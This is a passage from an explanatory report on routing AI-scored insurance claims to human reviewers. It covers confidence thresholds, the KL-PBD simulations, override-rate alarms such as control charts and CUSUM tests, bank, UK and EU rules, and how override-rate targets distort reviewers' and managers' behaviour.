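After ten clean reviews, this is only 25%, so the system keeps routing cases to reviewers. An insurer with perfect reviewers and no queue would need an accuracy of 96%, which takes about 340 clean reviews in a row. The method therefore sends more cases to people at first, but those reviews show which confidence levels are reliable.

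#### The cost of a queue

Each routed case can also delay the cases behind it. Saketos and colleagues prove that the best policy routes a case when the expected cost of an AI error is greater than the combined cost of the review and the delay it causes. The threshold therefore falls as the queue grows.

Suppose the insurer has a backlog, and adding one more claim causes $3 of delay costs. A review then costs $7 instead of $4. With the usual reviewers, the break-even error rate rises from 8.4% to 12.0%, and the threshold falls from 0.916 to 0.88. The claims at 0.85 are still worth reviewing unless the delay costs more than $5.45 a claim, in which case the insurer should accept them automatically until the backlog shrinks. The lower threshold is a temporary response to the backlog and doesn't mean the AI has become more accurate.

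A backlog can also distort the override rate. Suppose 2,000 of the month's 20,000 routed claims are still waiting for documents, and reviewers will override half of them. The override rate is 17.5% among the 18,000 finished claims, but it will be 20.7% once all 20,000 are finished. The insurer should group claims by the month they arrived and calculate O only once nearly all of them have closed.

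#### Simulated results

The researchers tested KL-PBD in simulations with the language models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, on two sets of maths questions and one of medical questions. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. Each error carried a penalty of 1, each review 0.25, and each case in the queue 0.03 per round. One question arrived each round, but the expert could finish a review in only 35% of rounds. The researchers compared each method's total penalty with that of an ideal policy that was given the true accuracy at every confidence level.

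On the maths questions, the scores were informative, and trusting them worked about as well as KL-PBD over 100,000 questions. On the medical questions, agreement among a model's answers was a poor guide to whether they were correct. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Trusting the scores there produced 20 to 65 times the excess cost of KL-PBD+, a less cautious version of KL-PBD.

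KL-PBD+ had the lowest excess cost in all six combinations of model and question set, in one case as little as a quarter of KL-PBD's. The method that based its decisions on average accuracy suffered from the early trap. Methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse when experts were slow, but accounting for the queue didn't help when experts answered immediately.

Saketos and colleagues also prove limits on the excess cost. If the AI's accuracy at every level is clearly above or below the threshold, the excess cost grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. If its accuracy at some levels is very close to the threshold, the excess cost can grow with the square root of that number. No method can do much better in general. An insurer would therefore take longest to learn about claims near the threshold, although a wrong decision on any one of them costs little.

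These results assume that experts are always right. If the insurer's less careful reviewers supplied the labels, the algorithm would estimate that the AI is right on 90.5% of claims at 0.85, the same false figure that distorted the recalibration. More reviews would only tighten the estimate around that figure. The algorithm's caution protects against small samples but not against errors that reviewers miss, so the insurer would first have to correct the labels using s and f.

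The simulations also kept the AI's accuracy constant. Once KL-PBD accepts a confidence level, it gets few or no new reviews at that level, so it could miss a later rise in errors. The insurer can fix this by continuing to send a small random share of accepted claims to adjudicators and adding their answers to the data the algorithm learns from.

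## Using override rates as alarms and targets

Updating the threshold depends on seeded cases, adjudication and audits, which take weeks to build up. The override rate O is available from the log every evening with no extra work, so it is a suitable alarm, provided the insurer can tell a real change from chance and doesn't infer too much from it.

### Change or chance

O varies from month to month even if nothing changes, because each month brings different claims. The typical size of this variation, the standard error, is

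√(O × (1 − O) / number of claims),

and the 95% margin is about twice that. For a rate of 20.7% on 20,000 routed claims, the margin is about 0.6 percentage points. A comparison of two months has a wider margin, about 0.8 points, because both months vary. The fall from 20.7% to 13.5% in the earlier example is nine times as large, so chance can't explain it. Either the model or the reviewers must have changed.

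Rates for individual reviewers are much noisier. Suppose 50 reviewers share the queue and each handles 400 claims. The margin for one reviewer is then about 4 points, so a typical reviewer's rate could easily fall anywhere from 16.7% to 24.7%. If all 50 were equally good, two or three would still fall outside that range in an average month, and there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. A manager who questioned everyone outside the range would mostly be asking about differences due to chance.

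Widening the range to three standard errors, from 14.6% to 26.8%, cuts the chance of any false alarm among the 50 reviewers to about 13%, but it also makes real problems easier to miss. A reviewer who caught only 60% of errors, instead of the usual 80%, would have an expected override rate of 16.1% and would fall outside the wider range in only about one month in five. Pooling three months of claims raises the chance of noticing her to about 85%.

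Some poor reviewers would not stand out by their override rates. A reviewer who caught 60% of errors and changed 9% of right answers would have an expected override rate of 20.7%, exactly the average. Her 400 claims would end with about 65 wrong outcomes, compared with 28 for a typical colleague.

These comparisons also assume that software assigns claims at random. With the usual reviewers, the override rate is 30.0% for claims scored at 0.65 and 14.6% for claims scored at 0.85, so a reviewer who specializes in doubtful claims could have twice the rate of an equally skilled colleague. If the insurer assigns claims by difficulty, it should use these two rates to calculate the expected number of overrides for each reviewer's mix of claims, then compare the actual number with that.

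### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart applies the same reasoning to a rate over time. Walter Shewhart devised it in the 1920s for factory production. The insurer plots O for each day or week, with a centre line at the usual rate and limits three standard errors above and below it. With 1,000 reviews a day, the limits are 16.9% and 24.5%. A point falls outside them by chance about once in 370 days. The fall to 13.5% would almost certainly trigger the alarm on its first day.

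The centre line should stay fixed until the insurer has a known reason to move it, such as a new threshold. Managers who compare each month only with the one before can miss a slow decline. If O fell by half a point every month, about three quarters of the monthly comparisons would stay within the 0.8-point margin, but after a year O would be down 6 points.

Control charts are slow to detect small, lasting changes, because they judge each point separately. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations instead. Take a team that reviews 500 claims a week, and suppose its catch rate slips from 80% to 72%. Its override rate falls from 20.7% to 18.9%, well inside the weekly limits of 15.3% and 26.1%. To look for a fall of this size, the insurer keeps a running total in percentage points:

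new total = old total + (20.7 − this week's rate) − 0.9,

and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. The 0.9 is half of the fall that the insurer wants to detect, and it stops ordinary variation from building up. The alarm sounds when the total passes 9, which is five standard errors. At the new rate of 18.9%, the total grows by about 0.9 a week, so the alarm takes about ten weeks on average. The control chart would take nearly a year. Both would raise a false alarm about a falling rate less than once in ten years.

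With a large queue, by contrast, the limits are so narrow that harmless changes push O outside them. For a month of 20,000 claims, they are only 0.9 points on either side. If claims scored at 0.65 rose from 40% to 48% of the queue, perhaps after a storm, O would reach 21.9% and set off the alarm, although the model and the reviewers were performing as before. Claims from one storm also resemble each other, so their outcomes are less independent than the formula assumes. The insurer can draw a separate chart for each band of scores, or base the limits on how much the rate has varied in months when nothing was wrong.

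### Finding the cause

An alarm shows that something changed but not what. The next table gives the usual effects of eight changes on O and three other measures. Audit error is the error rate the random audit finds among auto-accepted claims.

| What changed | O | Review time per claim | Seeded catch rate | Audit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More doubtful claims arrive | Up | Up | Little change | Little change |
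| The model improves at every score | Down | Little change | Little change, or down | Down |
| The model gets worse at every score | Up | Up | Little change | Up |
| The model becomes confidently wrong about a new invoice layout | No change | No change | No change | Up |
| Reviewers check less carefully | Down | Down | Down | No change |
| Reviewers become too eager to override | Up | Varies | No change, or up | No change |
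| The insurer changes a rule but the AI applies the old one | Up | Up at first | Little change | Up |
| The insurer raises the threshold | Down | Down | Little change, or down | Down |

The catch rate and the audit are the main ways to tell why O has fallen. Careless reviewing lowers the catch rate on seeded cases but can't affect the audit, because adjudicators do it. A better model lowers audit error. If O falls while the catch rate and audit error both stay level, the queue probably contains easier claims, and the distribution of confidence scores should show that.

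Some rows show the same changes in O and audit error. A worse model and an outdated rule both raise O and audit error, but the outdated rule should also produce a cluster of overrides with the same reason. Doubtful claims and overeager reviewers both raise O without changing audit error. The insurer can tell them apart by checking the mix of scores and the false override rate from adjudication. Two changes can also happen together. If the model improves and reviewers check less carefully as a result, O falls for both reasons, and the catch rate falls along with audit error.

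Review time is the weakest of the four measures. *Override Rate Analysis*, a guide to documenting compliance with the EU's AI Act, recommends that experts set a minimum time for a meaningful review and that organisations look at the whole distribution as well as the average. An average can hide many very short reviews. If reviewers spent 10 seconds on each of 18,000 claims and 10 minutes on each of the other 2,000, the average would be 69 seconds. Still, a short review may be enough for a simple typed invoice, and a long one may mean that the reviewer left the claim open during a break.

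The other measures also respond more slowly than O, so an insurer will often know that something has changed weeks before it can tell what changed. To find out sooner, it can have adjudicators check a few hundred recent claims from the queue instead of waiting for the monthly programme.

### Overrides in US bank supervision

Banks have tracked overrides of statistical models for decades, but their supervisors have disagreed about what a high rate means, and even the same supervisor has given different interpretations. In a bulletin on credit scoring, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997), which supervises national banks, told managers to review how overridden decisions turned out. It also listed "excessive overrides" among the misuses of scoring models that examiners had seen at banks. On this reading, a high rate means that staff are ignoring a sound model.

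In credit scoring, a high-side override is the refusal of an applicant who scored above the cutoff, and a low-side override is the approval of one who scored below it. The FDIC manual calculates high-side overrides as a share of all applicants above the cutoff and low-side overrides as a share of all applicants below it. Only low-side overrides create loans whose repayment the bank can observe, so high-side overrides bring back the selective labels problem.

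Splitting the rate by direction would help the insurer too. Suppose the AI recommends paying 15,000 of the routed claims and refusing 5,000. One month, reviewers turn 2,642 payments into refusals and 1,500 refusals into payments. The next month, the numbers are 3,142 and 1,000. O is 20.7% both times, so a manager who looked only at O would miss that reviewers have become much harsher. They now overturn 20% of the AI's refusals instead of 30%, and 20.9% of its payments instead of 17.6%.

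The FDIC manual treats both a high and a very low number of exceptions (loans that a bank approves against its own policy) as possible warnings. Many exceptions may mean that standards are slipping, while having almost none may mean that the policy is too vague to break. The manual gives no figure for either.

By 2011, supervisors had changed their emphasis, and OCC guidance (2011) described overrides as an indication that a model has limitations or isn't performing as intended. If the rate is high, or if overrides consistently improve results, "it is often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment". The second condition is better because it requires the bank to check whether the overrides were right. The first repeats the common mistake of blaming the model for whatever reviewers do. The guidance is more careful about comparing a model with a rival model, noting that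 the rival's output is only another prediction, so a difference doesn't prove the first model wrong. The same reasoning applies when a reviewer disagrees with a model.

Neither condition is easy to apply to confidence routing. In the running example, 89% of overrides correct an error, so overrides consistently improve results. This is expected, because the threshold sends reviewers the claims the AI is most likely to get wrong. If the insurer treated this as a sign of a bad model, it would have to keep rebuilding the model indefinitely. A better sign would be a cluster of correct overrides with a common cause that the AI could learn, such as a policy excess it keeps missing.

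US supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, omits the earlier passage on overrides and gives no reason for the omission. Supervisors still expect banks to monitor models, compare their outputs with real outcomes and listen to the people who use them. They may have dropped the passage simply because the new document is shorter and built on general principles, so its absence isn't evidence that they now consider override rates uninformative.

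The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, described there as novel and rapidly evolving, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. It therefore still applies to a bank's conventional scoring model, but not to overrides of a language model the bank uses to read documents. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, though supervisors can still act against unsafe practices.

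### UK and EU rules

*Human review*, part of an AI auditing toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects organisations to log when and why reviewers override the AI. The toolkit doesn't specify a healthy override rate. *Human review* also expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and to have a written test plan with sample sizes, target accuracy rates and tolerances. Its optional measures include "mystery shopping exercises", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The description is brief and not entirely clear, but the idea is close to seeded cases.

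The ICO's newer guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), treats a decision as solely automated unless a person with the authority and competence to change it has assessed it before it takes effect. This applies to each decision separately, so spot checks don't add human involvement to the decisions nobody checks. The insurer's 80,000 auto-accepted claims would therefore be solely automated, however good its random audit is. This is allowed, but if the decisions significantly affect customers, the insurer must provide safeguards such as a way to contest them. The guidance mentions the denial of insurance among the effects to consider.

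Review doesn't guarantee human involvement either. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruitment tool that marks applicants red, amber or green. Managers were trained to look at every score, but they concentrated on the green applicants and glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button. An overall override rate could easily hide this, because if managers turned down many green applicants after careful reading, the total would look healthy while the rate for red applicants was close to zero. As in credit scoring, the remedy is to measure a separate rate for each answer the AI gives.

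This guidance still appears to be a draft. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says that the regulator will withdraw the previous version once it has finished the new one, which will also feed into a statutory code of practice. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report dated 13 November 2026, still lists the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Organisations can use the draft as a guide to the regulator's thinking but should expect changes.

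Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and override their output or decide not to use them. It doesn't set an override rate, so neither a low nor a high O violates it, although a rate near zero might make an inspector ask whether people could really override the system.

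Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so software that handles windscreen claims would probably fall outside it.

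### Testing the usual bands

Since regulators give no numbers, consultants and compliance guides have supplied some. According to *Override Rate Analysis*, a rate consistently below 2–5% may indicate automation bias, and one above 20–30% may indicate a poor model or reviewers who disagree with its logic. The guide gives no source for these figures. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* also puts the lower limit at 5%, though it notes that a low rate may just mean the AI is accurate. But Anaptyss' *SR 11-7 Compliance*, a vendor's advice for banks, gives 5% in a quarter as an example of a rate high enough that it should trigger an alert.

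Part of the conflict may come from the choice of denominator. Anaptyss counts overrides as a share of decisions, which in a bank may include decisions that nobody reviews. The insurer would pass Anaptyss' test if its override rate were measured against all claims (4.1%), but fail it badly if measured against routed claims (20.7%).

The bands do poorly in the running example even with the right denominator. In the next table, the model and reviewers stay the same and only the threshold changes. Monthly cost includes reviews and the errors that remain after them.

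| Threshold | Routed claims | O | Verdict of a 5–20% band | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8,000 | 30.0% | Too high | $443,600 |
| 0.90 | 20,000 | 20.7% | Slightly too high | $378,200 |
| 0.97 | 40,000 | 13.8% | Healthy | $435,200 |
| None, every claim reviewed | 100,000 | 7.8% | Healthy | $805,400 |

The cheapest threshold fails the test even though the most expensive policy passes it easily. With an upper limit of 30%, both the threshold of 0.90 and reviewing every claim would pass. The upper limit is mainly a test of how selective the threshold is. A manager who responded to a "poor model" alarm by reviewing more claims would bring O back into the band and lose money.

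The lower limit is more useful, but it triggers very late. Reviewers who catch only 52% of errors still have an override rate of 13.5%, far above any of the suggested floors. If reviewers change 2% of right answers, O doesn't fall below 5% until they miss about 85% of errors. The limit can also flag careful reviewers. The usual reviewers would override only 3.8% of claims scored at 0.99, because 99% of those answers are right.

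Having a band is still reasonable. It needs only the log, so a small organisation that can't afford seeded cases can use it from the first day. It will catch crude failures, such as a team that accepts everything or a software update that stops recording overrides. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a manager to explain away an odd figure. If an alarm takes only a few hours to check, it can be wrong quite often and still be worth having, as long as people investigate it and don't automatically move the threshold.

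The insurer can do better by calculating its own band. *Override Rate Analysis* itself recommends an expected range based on the system's documented accuracy, which is sounder advice than its general figures. Suppose the insurer's tests put the error rate of routed claims at 23%, and it is content with a catch rate between 75% and 85% and a false override rate between 2% and 4%. The lowest override rate consistent with those limits is

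0.75 × 0.23 + 0.02 × 0.77 = 18.8%,

and the highest is 22.6%. At a threshold of 0.97, where 14% of the routed answers are wrong, the same standards give a band from 12.2% to 15.3%. The insurer therefore has to recalculate after every change to the threshold or the model. Even then, a rate inside the band doesn't prove that the reviewers meet the standards.

ThinkTech suggests comparing the override rate instead with the rate during the first weeks of use, when reviewers were presumably more alert. This needs no estimate of the error rate. But staff may override a new system more often until they trust it, and the baseline goes out of date when the model improves.

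### When the rate becomes a target

The override rate works as an alarm only while nobody has a reason to manipulate it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people are judged by it. The override rate is especially vulnerable because a reviewer can change it with one click, and the log doesn't show whether the click was right.

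Suppose the insurer's managers decide that an override rate, O, of 20.7% is too high and tell reviewers to get it below 15%. Reviewers start overriding only when they feel certain. Their catch rate falls from 80% to 60% and their false override rate from 3% to 1%, which brings O down to 14.6%. Each month they spoil 308 fewer right answers but miss 920 more errors. This costs the insurer $61,200 a month, and the loss doesn't appear in the log.

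In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that managers at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length that an algorithm predicted. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline. The company said that the algorithm was a guide and didn't make coverage decisions. The target applied to days of care, not the number of overrides, but it left staff very little room to disagree with the algorithm. The EDPS reported that some managers in Poland's public employment service discouraged or banned overrides. In both cases, a low rate of disagreement would reflect pressure from managers more than the algorithm's accuracy.

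A minimum override rate can also fail, because reviewers can meet it without catching more errors. Suppose reviewers catch only 10% of errors and change 1% of correct answers. They override 614 claims a month, or 3.1%, and the insurer demands at least 5%. The easiest way to comply is to make trivial changes to another 386 claims a month, such as rewording a letter or correcting a payment by a few cents. The override rate reaches 5%, but the catch rate stays at 10%. This is a prediction from the incentives, and documented cases of such quotas are much harder to find than cases of pressure against overriding. But the ICO's examples of managers who click through rejections suggest that people will meet a formal review requirement without reviewing carefully.

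Procedures can push the override rate down even when no one sets a target. Anaptyss recommends that employees justify each override in writing, that a manager approve it, and that a committee review the important or frequent ones. Workers in Allegheny County also needed a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged call uninvestigated. Such rules make sense because a second person may stop a bad override. But if each override took ten extra minutes, the insurer's 4,142 overrides would add about 690 hours of work a month. Accepting the AI's answer would still take one click, so a tired reviewer could save time by accepting it on a doubtful claim.

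That bias would go away if accepting a recommendation took as much effort as overriding it. ThinkTech suggests asking reviewers for a brief reason when they accept, too. Doing this for all 15,858 acceptances would take a lot of time, so the insurer might ask for reasons on a random tenth of them. It could also let reviewers override freely and have adjudicators check a sample afterwards, which would keep the second opinion without making it harder to override.

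Targets also distort the behaviour of managers and developers. If the team that maintains the AI earns a bonus for a low override rate, it can raise the threshold to 0.97 and collect the bonus for a change that costs the insurer $57,000 a month. It could also reclassify inconvenient overrides as matters of taste and leave them out of the rate. The FDIC manual covers a similar problem with exceptions to lending policy, and directs examiners to check whether dropping or changing their codes has made the records unreliable.

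If the insurer wants to reward good reviewing, it is safer to use the catch rate and the false override rate together. Overriding everything would raise the catch rate but also the false override rate, so the surest way to do well on both is to judge claims correctly. Each reviewer sees too few seeds to justify an individual bonus, so any bonus should go to the whole team.
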